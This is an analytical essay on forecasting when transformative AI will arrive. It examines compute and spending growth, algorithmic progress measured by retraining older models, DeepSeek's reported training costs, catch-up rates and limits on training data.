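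The second change is much less certain than the first, because Epoch AI measured growth rates, whereas Crox estimated the 2.5% himself. He had some evidence from METR, an organization that tests AI systems on long tasks. In its tests on research-engineering problems, the best models of 2024 scored as well as human experts who were given about four hours. But he acknowledged that such results were hard to convert into a percentage of all research tasks.

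Shortening the distance between partial and full automation can also make the date of full automation later or earlier, depending on what is held fixed. Davidson's interactive model holds the requirement for full automation fixed, so a shorter distance means that AI becomes useful to researchers only near the end, and full automation comes later because they get less help along the way. Crox's aggressive scenario cuts the distance from 6 to 4.5 orders of magnitude while holding fixed what AI can do today, which puts full automation closer and makes the date earlier.

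### The requirement is still a guess

The growth data do not measure how much compute transformative AI needs. But we can keep Cotra's compute requirements and change only the growth rate to see how much the forecast changes.

GPT-4.5's training used 10²⁶ operations. Algorithms had improved threefold a year for five years, so matching it with the methods of 2020 would have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁸ operations. Cotra's medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴, which is 6.1 orders of magnitude more. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, developers would reach that anchor in about six years, in early 2031. They would reach the short-horizon anchor in 2027 and the long-horizon anchor in 2034. At the growth rate Cotra expected, the short- and long-horizon dates would be almost thirteen years apart instead of seven, so faster growth makes the choice of anchor less important.

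This holds only while the growth continues. Six more years of growth at 3.6 times a year would bring the physical compute for one training run to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. Crox expected energy supply to become a serious obstacle at around 10²⁹, and thought that by about 2030 a leading company would need close to $1 trillion of data centers to stay on the trend. If growth slows before developers reach the required compute, the anchors' dates spread apart again, and the dates for the anchors that require the most compute move well into the future.

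Fast algorithmic progress also gives a small reason to expect a *later* date. By early 2025, effective compute had passed 10²⁸ operations, the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, and AI had not transformed the world. That anchor, her lowest estimate of the compute required, was therefore probably too low. She gave it little weight, though, and removing it leaves the median of her forecast in the medium-horizon range.

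### How the critics' corrections turned out

Of the people who proposed changes to these models before the data came in, those who expected slower growth in hardware or spending have done badly so far. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* gave an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. It expected prices to fall more slowly, which amounts to gains in computing per dollar of at most 19% to 26% a year, well below the 35% to 60% in Crox's data. One person had objected in a reply that the price of AI training could fall faster than the price of computing in general, because of specialized chips, better networking and less precise arithmetic.

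Another reply to the same comment argues that chip progress would have to slow before about 2080 unless manufacturers find a cheaper way to continue it, though nobody can test this yet. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. A leading factory cost $17 billion in 2020, so at these rates one factory would cost the whole of world output by about 2080.

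The superforecasters in Hadshar's comparison made a larger error on spending. They predicted that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million, less than a tenth of the estimate for GPT-4.5. They were right that methods would improve faster than Cotra assumed, but the halving time they predicted was still more than twice as long as the one Ho and colleagues measured.

Marius Hobbhahn's 2022 revision came closest to the later data. He used a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years for algorithmic progress and assumed that a transformative model could run on less compute than a brain. His median was 2036. He revised in the right direction, but his halving time was still about twice the later measurement. Only one of the disagreements he listed, about chip prices, lengthened timelines, and in December 2023 he wrote that he had probably been wrong about it. By then his median for AGI was 2030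 or earlier.

The blogger nostalgebraist objected more generally, in Astral Codex Ten's summary, that Cotra's elaborate model mostly repeated an assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, would continue. This objection implies a later date only if the trend breaks, and so far it has not broken enough to matter. Nostalgebraist also noted in an aside that the algorithmic forecast depended on a single paper about image recognition. That forecast was the part of the model that turned out to be wrong, but its reliance on one paper did not show whether it was too high or too low.

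A reviewer of Davidson's model gave five independent arguments for later medians. One concerned the parameter for how much research speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by about five years under the model's best-guess settings. The parameter matters most once AI systems can do the work of huge numbers of researchers, so data from 2020 to 2025 provide little evidence about its value.

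### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

Growth in compute matters only because it makes AI more capable, and people have made forecasts about capabilities too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them, including his own:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
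| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
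| When AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were more optimistic than most, but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by this point.

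Todd attributes many of his errors to how he handled the faster progress that began in 2024. In early 2025 he did not know whether it would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He had corrected this by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. After such a correction, a forecaster no longer has this reason to expect progress to exceed the forecast.

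Other forecasts from the same period were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the top score at the end of 2025 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 88%. The actual score was 81%. Some forecasters had expected rapid gains because many companies were training their models to do well on that test.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Todd reported in October 2026 that the figure had been 70% to 90% overall. But even this scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

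An older analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found that users of the forecasting platform Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of compute. Someone who checked only the compute forecasts would have concluded that AI was progressing more slowly than forecast.

Cotra's error therefore gives no reason to shorten a forecast that already uses the corrected growth rate. Such a forecast could be too early if algorithmic progress slows. Crox kept Davidson's assumption that each doubling of research inputs (researchers and computing power) produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. To match a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, he had to suppose that these inputs were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. If they grew by a factor of only 1.5, then under the same assumption efficiency would grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year, the rate Hernandez and Brown measured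 in 2020.

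## Retraining older models to see where progress came from

The corrected forecast assumes that methods improve about threefold a year. Ho and colleagues estimated a similar rate by comparing models that other researchers had already trained. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tested the estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training old and new designs side by side. They concluded that most of the gain came from two changes that help more as compute grows.

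### The estimate they tested

Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law, in which a language model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) falls as developers add parameters and data. They assumed that each parameter and each word of data becomes more useful by a constant factor every year. From 2014 to 2023, their best-fitting rate compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues give the same number for 2012 to 2023.

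Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation. They did not see a gain of even 10,000 anywhere in their data, and they warned that some improvements may help only large models. Their main formula cannot represent such improvements, because its gain depends only on the year. They also tried formulas in which the benefit of scaling changes over time, and these fitted the data about as well.

### Putting old parts back

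Gundlach and colleagues began with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The modern versions saved these amounts:

- Normalization, which keeps the signals inside the network at a stable size: a factor of 1.87, from moving it to an earlier point in each layer.
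- The optimizer, the rule for adjusting parameters during training: 1.67.
- The way the network represents word order: 1.44.
- The activation function, a simple operation applied throughout the network: 1.17.
- The schedule for changing the size of the training steps: less than 1.05.

Multiplying these factors overstates their combined effect. When the researchers reverted everything on the list except the optimizer at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, while multiplying the separate results gives 3.55. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017, which reads text in order and carries a memory forward. The measured efficiency gain was a factor of 7.9, while the separate gains multiply to 21.7.

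Their explanation is that parts work best with other parts from the same period. A modern car with a Model T engine might drive worse than an actual Model T, so replacing only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

Published estimates for improvements the retraining experiments did not test contribute further factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. With these included, the total gain is about 76-fold, roughly 290 times too small to explain a 22,000-fold gain.

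### A gain that grows with compute

The missing factor could come from the size of the experiments. A *compute-equivalent gain* is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. Gundlach and colleagues treat this gain as a function of compute, *f(C)*, so if the old method uses compute *C*, the new one reaches the same loss with *C / f(C)*. *f* is constant for scale-independent improvements and rises with *C* for the kind of scale-dependent improvement that matters here.

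To find out which kind the Transformer is, they trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. Text is partly unpredictable, so they subtracted from every loss the 1.9 that no model can remove. To reach a remaining loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. This is the same measurement as the combined gain above. To reach 2.5, the LSTM needed 29 times as much.

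The curves they fitted to these runs are:

LSTM: remaining loss = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: remaining loss = 86.2 × C^−0.093

Setting the two losses equal and solving for the Transformer's compute gives *f(C)* ≈ C^0.28 / 4,200. Because the published coefficients are rounded, this reproduces the measured gains only roughly:

| Total loss | LSTM compute (FLOP) | Transformer compute (FLOP) | Gain |
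|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 4.0 | 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 49 |
| 3.2 | 10²² | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

Each thousandfold increase in the LSTM's compute makes the gain about seven times larger. Someone who compared the two designs at one LSTM budget, and years later at a budget a thousand times larger, would record a sevenfold algorithmic improvement even though neither design had changed.

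The gain is even larger when the fixed compute budget is the Transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues appear to have calculated their figures for particular years this way, and they extrapolate a gain of about 77 at 2017 compute levels.

The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the design chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use mixture-of-experts. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero.

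### Where the 3,360-fold gain comes from

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, a team at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on a larger model. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow equally. At large scales, the gain from switching to the newer advice rises with compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas and assumed that developers had followed the older advice, which is uncertain for many models.

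For a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, they multiply three factors:

- 352 for replacing the LSTM with a Transformer that follows the 2020 advice
- 3.7 for switching to the Chinchilla proportions
- 2.6 for everything else, including the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts

The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. Measured in orders of magnitude, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it. These figures are from the latest version of the paper. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gives 6,930-fold and "close to 90%", so the total roughly halved between versions but the share hardly changed.

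The total is uncertain because the experiments were small. At the settings in the paper, the largest Transformer run used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure is an extrapolation across almost five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two fitted exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, the total would be 485 or 35,860, respectively. The two scale-dependent changes remain the largest part of the total across this range. The researchers also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might close some of the gap with Transformers.

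Two other projects measured progress at small scale, and both found less than a threefold yearly gain:

- Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, analyzed a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on the same chips and data. From GPT-2's release in 2019 to 2026, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year.
- Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. Newer data alone gave a gain of 12 and newer recipes alone 3.7, but the newest of both together gave only 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years.

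The contest results also give a reason to doubt the MIT accounting. They imply a gain of 6.8 from 2019 to 2023, whereas the paper's method predicts 2.9. Gundlach suspects that contestants found tricks that work only on small models, but also thinks the paper probably missed some innovations.

Anson Ho, the lead author of the original estimate, largely accepted that scale matters. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he objected mainly to the long extrapolation. He also pointed out that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent methods. He guessed that all software progress, including better data and training after the main run, was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

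### What counts as algorithmic progress

Ho's tenfold and the contest's 1.6 are so far apart partly because they measure different things. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, sorts the improvements into five groups in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026):

- Better core learning methods. Beyond the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he thinks these gave less than a tenfold gain from 2018 to early 2026, or around 30% a year.
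- Techniques that let a model handle long texts. He considers them important but has no number for them.
- Tuning for particular hardware. This might save a factor of 20 over a careless first attempt, but it has a ceiling, since a chip cannot be more than 100% busy.
- Better data, including text that larger models write to train smaller ones.
- New abilities that efficiency does not capture well, such as long reasoning before an answer.

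He argues that people also count some progress twice. Suppose a company's chips are busy 60% of the time. It buys more chips, coordination problems reduce this to 40%, and its engineers get it back to 60%. If the company records both a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and the larger number of chips, it has counted the return to 60% as progress. He suspects this partly explains why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that algorithms improve about fourfold a year.

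Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2's performance. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, while nanochat costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. He roughly splits this drop into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for core methods, 2.5 for tuning and 8 for data. Without the hardware factor, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. The split shows that his account can fit the total, but he chose the factors to make it fit.

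Commenters on the post raised several objections, including that reasoning can be measured as efficiency because a small model trained to reason can match a larger model without that training. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do a task will underestimate the pace of progress if they leave out reasoning on the grounds that it does not reduce loss. Byrnes replied that he had not meant to play down advances like reasoning, only to show that they do not explain the estimates he was criticizing.

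Another commenter listed more than a dozen techniques that the MIT team had not tested, all from recent Chinese models. One was an optimizer said to double efficiency on its own. A team member replied that the paper covers only innovations up to the first half of 2023, the same period as the estimate it examines. That is a fair defense, but it means the paper does not measure how fast methods have improved since then.

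The same critic cited Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that matched the scores of two open model families from 2023 on a test of everyday reasoning with about a tenth of their compute. Nothing in Gopher's published method obviously explained the difference. Byrnes thought the data might explain it, since DeepMind had trained Gopher on about twenty times as much text from books.

### Slower at fixed compute, or faster at the next scale

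*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the MIT result to argue for both longer and shorter timelines. Its figures come from an older version of the MIT paper, in which the total gain by 2025 was a factor of 21,400. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain falls to a factor of 155.

The argument for slower progress is that past gains needed growing compute. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubled about every 13 months at fixed compute, compared with the 8 months that Ho and colleagues found. Gundlach spreads the same 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023, for a doubling time of about 18 months. Almost all of that gain came from the Transformer, so without another such invention, progress would be much slower.

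This reading assumes that future methods will resemble past ones, and it pushes the forecast date back most if compute stops growing. With compute fixed, a tenfold gain from algorithms takes 2.1 years if they improve threefold a year and 4.9 years if they improve 1.6-fold. A standard forecast that multiplies separate terms for compute and algorithms would underestimate the delay from a shortage of chips or energy, because the shortage would slow both.

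It can also matter while compute is still growing. Cotra's compute requirement assumes the methods of 2020, which already included the Transformer, so the Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM doesn't lower it. The two small-scale projects compare later methods with those of 2019, which is nearly the right starting point. In the simplified calculation, with twelve orders of magnitude to cross and physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the wait is 15.8 years if algorithms improve 1.6-fold a year, 11.6 years if they improve threefold, and 7.7 years with Ho's guess of tenfold. The 1.6 figure could easily be too low for large models, and it leaves out reasoning.

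The argument for faster progress assumes that each new level of compute makes a new pool of methods worth using. If so, we can infer little from today's methods about what researchers could find at, say, 10³² operations, where almost nobody has looked. A discovery might even be more valuable if it comes later. In Forethought's example, an improvement that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 today could cut it by a factor of 100 if somebody finds it later and applies it to much larger runs.

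There is some evidence for such pools. The MIT team treated the gain from mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites one study that puts it at 7 for runs of 10²² operations and another that puts it at 20 for 10²⁰. In both studies, the gain keeps growing with compute. Training a model to reason by rewarding correct answers also seems to need scale, because a model that almost never succeeds gets too few rewards to learn from. Other gains shrink as compute grows. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering out poor data helps small runs, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

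This argument shortens timelines only if compute keeps growing and larger scales offer at least as much room for improvement as smaller ones did. If we only stop trusting the past rate of progress, the forecast becomes more uncertain in both directions. Forethought suggests that larger scales may offer more room for improvement, since human brains are largely scaled-up primate brains but can do far more, and organizing 10,000 people well achieves more than organizing ten. These analogies make the idea plausible, but we can't use them to estimate how much faster progress would be.

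The rate at which models improve can change suddenly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's record of how well 13 of its models predicted the company's own code. A measure of the models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, then by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

The jump could have happened without researchers finding better methods more quickly. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up this kind of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research to much larger runs. If so, the jump fits the view that methods produce gains when compute grows, but it is not evidence that the next pool of methods is richer.

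### Whether ideas or compute deserve the credit

These results give some support to critics who say that compute models undervalue ideas. Two ideas account for most of the reconstructed gain, and on the MIT extrapolation, an LSTM would have needed about 1,300 times as much compute to match a well-proportioned Transformer in 2023. But at the smallest scale tested, all the improvements together increased compute efficiency by a factor of only 7.9. The gain from better algorithms therefore depends on how much compute is used. A forecast that multiplies a compute term by a separate algorithmic term leaves out this dependence, whichever term it emphasizes.

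Whether the need for ideas delays AI depends on how easily researchers find them as compute grows. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. By then, even a poor version might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, so somebody would almost certainly notice. If compute growth makes the necessary ideas this easy to find, forecasters need to add little time for them.

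Gundlach and colleagues are less confident. A scale-dependent method can look unimpressive in a small test, or even worse than the old one, so researchers may overlook it until somebody pays for a large run. Gundlach and colleagues expect long periods of small refinements between rare design changes. This pattern is closer to the jumps Yudkowsky had in mind when he proposed his backtests. Such jumps can make a forecast too early or too late.

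The experiments give less support to the critique that a new idea could replace compute. For a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the algorithmic progress up to 2023 may have been equivalent to only a 20-fold increase in compute, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. The largest gains went to developers who could already afford large runs. Ho and colleagues likewise found no compelling evidence that combining all the modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger one.

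That history covers only one family of methods, though, and Byrnes argues from it that progress could be sudden. If researchers get close to the best possible efficiency soon after adopting an approach, a completely new approach could also become efficient soon after its discovery. He expects a successor to language models that needs very little compute, and considers the history of language models only weak evidence for how quickly it would improve. These experiments trained only language models, so his expectation that a successor will need little compute requires other support.

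## DeepSeek and what cheap training shows

The retraining experiments suggest that new methods mostly benefit developers who can already afford large runs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, seemed to show the opposite. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that came close to the best American models on some tasks, and reported that training it cost under $6 million. On January 20, 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

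### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours. According to heise online's *DeepSeek*, the company multiplied this by a hypothetical rent of $2 per chip-hour to estimate a training cost of just under $5.6 million. The figure excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek itself warned, earlier research and test runs.

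Some people suspected that DeepSeek was hiding part of the training cost, but the arithmetic in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* supports the company. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens:

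6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

At full speed the chips could have done this in under two weeks, but the run took 55 days. Epoch AI therefore found it more puzzling that the run had cost so much. The likely reason is that the parts of a mixture-of-experts model sit on different chips, which spend a lot of time exchanging data.

R1 added little to DeepSeek's training costs. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes sampling 16 answers to each question and rewarding the correct ones. In a first version trained only this way, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1 at $294,000, about a twentieth of V3's cost, as reported in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

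The largest cost missing from V3's $6 million figure is the rest of DeepSeek's spending. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei cites a report, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. If so, training V3 used about 4% of them. People who compared $6 million with the billions that American companies spend were comparing the cost of renting chips for one training run with the budget of a whole company. It is fairer to compare V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Amodei says cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

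The savings also took unusual skill. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* estimates that only three to five other labs had done this kind of optimization well.

### Three conclusions about timelines

V3 and R1 can support at least three conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive:

- Compute matters less than the forecasts assume, so advanced AI could come sooner. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that Chinese engineers were finding ways to do more with limited compute, and that American chip restrictions might be speeding up China's progress. If engineers can keep doing this, the compute requirement is lower than forecasters think.
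- V3's cost was close to the existing trend, so the forecast date stays where it was. This was Amodei's view.
- Cheaper training makes compute more valuable, so leading developers buy more of it and advanced AI comes sooner. Amodei also expected spending to rise for this reason, though he thought forecasts like his own already allowed for it.

### Whether V3 was cheaper than the trend

A forecast that includes algorithmic progress already assumes that models will get cheaper to train every year. V3 changes the forecast date only if it was cheaper to train than that assumption implies.

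Amodei judged that V3 was worse than the American models of a year earlier, by the equivalent of a twofold difference in compute. If training costs fall fourfold a year, as he estimates, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as those models. If "a few tens of millions" means $30 million, V3 cost between a fifth and a sixth as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If costs fall threefold a year instead, the expected cost is a sixth, which is almost exactly what V3 cost.

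Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, since he ran a competitor and was writing to defend export controls. But Epoch AI came to a similar view, estimating that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency. V3 looked more surprising next to Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute and did much worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes the gap to several design improvements that Llama lacked, some of which DeepSeek had already published in 2024.

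*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reports that standard formulas predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model like V3, close to the reported 2.8 million, and concludes that V3 still follows earlier scaling laws. This supports DeepSeek's accounting. However, the formulas don't predict how capable a model will be, so they can't be used to judge whether V3 was unusually good for its price.

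Even a real surprise of this kind would have changed the forecast only slightly. Suppose V3's methods were twice as efficient as the trend and every developer could adopt them at once. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the forecast date would move about three and a half months earlier (log₁₀(2) / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 0.29 years). A larger change would require DeepSeek to keep beating the trend.

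The low cost of R1 is even weaker evidence about later models. Amodei thought that companies had only just begun to scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, so that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains. He expected this stage to end as companies raised their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions. R1 also needed a model as capable as V3 to start from.

### Catching up is easier than getting there first

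DeepSeek matched performance that other companies had already reached. Amodei compared V3 with American models seven to ten months older, and R1 came out four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. Unlike the first company to reach a new level, a company that follows knows that the result is possible, may know roughly how others achieved it, and can train on text generated by the stronger model.

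The compute needed to match an existing model can therefore fall much faster than the frontier advances. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, estimates how fast it fell from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of score levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level, and about 60-fold a year when the levels were averaged and weighted by his confidence in each.

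The lines for individual levels range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The author's overall estimate was a more cautious 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. As a check, he compared two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3 came out seven and a half months later, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. A tenfold reduction in that time is about 40-fold a year.

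A commenter objected that the result came mostly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. An inefficient first model makes later progress look too fast. Suppose a company reaches some level of performance with 10²⁶ operations when the best available methods would have needed only 10²⁵, and a year later another company reaches it with 10²⁴. The measured gain is a hundredfold, but the best methods improved only tenfold.

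The author then repeated the calculation without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought that Grok 3 alone moved the average too much and that such scattered results made the method unreliable. The original post gives an example of the same problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached Grok 3's level about a week later with far less compute, although training efficiency had not improved tenfold in that week.

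By the end, the author and the commenter disagreed less than it first seemed. The author predicted that the compute needed to match one of DeepSeek's 2025 models would fall 20-fold in a year, and the commenter predicted about 13-fold. Both thought threefold a year was too low for catching up to an existing model. They also agreed that some of the measured gain might come from newer models being tuned to the benchmarks or having seen the questions in training. Reasoning also complicates the comparison, because it moves some of the compute from training to use. Alibaba's newer model was cheaper to train but cost more to run on the tests, because it wrote much longer answers.

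It would be a mistake to use the catch-up rate in a compute-based forecast, because the first developer of transformative AI will have no finished model to copy. Doing so would bring the date forward by almost four years in the simplified calculation with twelve orders of magnitude to cross, if 20-fold algorithmic progress replaced threefold from 2023 onward. Fast catch-up mainly shortens the time between the first transformative system and the second.

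### Whether cheaper training raises spending

Amodei argued that companies spend the savings from better methods on training smarter models, because a smarter model is worth so much. This is a claim about the elasticity of demand, or how strongly demand responds to price. If methods become three times as efficient, effective compute costs a third as much. With an elasticity of *e*, developers then buy 3ᵉ times as much effective compute, and their spending changes by a factor of 3ᵉ⁻¹.

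| Elasticity | Effective compute | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Falls to a third |
| 1 | 3 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 5.2 times as much | 1.7 times as much |

Nvidia's share price fell about 17% after R1 came out, which would make sense if investors expected an elasticity below 1. Amodei called the fall "baffling". Cotra's model is like the middle row, because it projects spending without taking training efficiency into account. If the elasticity is higher, an unexpected efficiency gain brings the date forward by more than her model predicts. However, the spending trend may already include this effect, since developers were improving their methods when the trend began.

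Spending has risen since DeepSeek's releases. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, almost three times as much as in 2024. Meta told investors that its AI agent, Muse, would become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and in the same quarter it raised the lower end of its investment plans by $5 billion.

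This is hard to reconcile with the idea that efficiency makes companies buy fewer chips, but it is weaker evidence that efficiency caused the increase. The totals include Amazon's other businesses and chips for running models as well as training them. Chittum (2026), discussing the same companies' results in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, observed that customers also wanted more AI. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so rising investment did not always mean larger training runs.

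Spending may also have less room to keep growing this fast. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter.

DeepSeek's own behavior is better evidence on whether efficiency can replace compute, because the company was famous for needing little compute but was still trying to get more. According to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, DeepSeek had a model with 1.6 trillion parameters by June 2026, more than twice as many as V3. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that the company's chief executive told investors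 that training on more Chinese-made chips was a major priority.

Cheap imitation could also *lengthen* timelines by making it less profitable to develop a new model first. R1 cost users $2.20 per million output tokens, against $60 for o1, and Epoch AI thought most of the difference came from OpenAI's profit margin. If competitors can match a new model within months and sell it at cost, investors may put less money into developing the next one. The spending figures show no sign of this so far, but falling cash flow could make investors care more about how soon competitors catch up.

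### How much compute new ideas took

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop new methods, which is another way to examine whether compute matters. Barnett cataloged 36 innovations that went into pretraining Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were based on. For each one, he added up the operations used in all the experiments in the original publication, where it gave enough detail. He also estimated the speed of the hardware.

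Many of the experiments were small. The paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips, while V3's training run took roughly 80,000 times as many. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation to test because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although some needed many chips at once. Barnett found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips.

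If future ideas take this little computation to develop, a shortage of chips will slow research less than it slows training. But excluding experiments that needed almost no computation, the operations used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. The computing power a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so spending on a typical experiment roughly doubled annually. If the growth in operations continued until 2028, the median innovation would take 10²⁴ operations, almost a third of V3's training run, and a slowdown in compute could hold back new methods as well.

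The increase may partly reflect how much compute researchers had, and with fewer chips they might have run smaller experiments and found the same things. But Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later work of checking that a method still helps large models. He also did not measure how much compute each innovation saves, so half of the innovations could represent much more or much less than half of the progress. A method whose benefits depend on scale, like the Transformer, can take little compute to invent but still need large training runs to show its value.

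## The shortage of training data

A larger training run normally needs more text as well as more chips. If developers run out of text, they may be able to afford compute that they cannot use well, and a forecast based only on compute will give too early a date. *The Data Wall is Important* makes this objection to straight-line extrapolations of past progress, arguing that one of the inputs behind that progress is running out.

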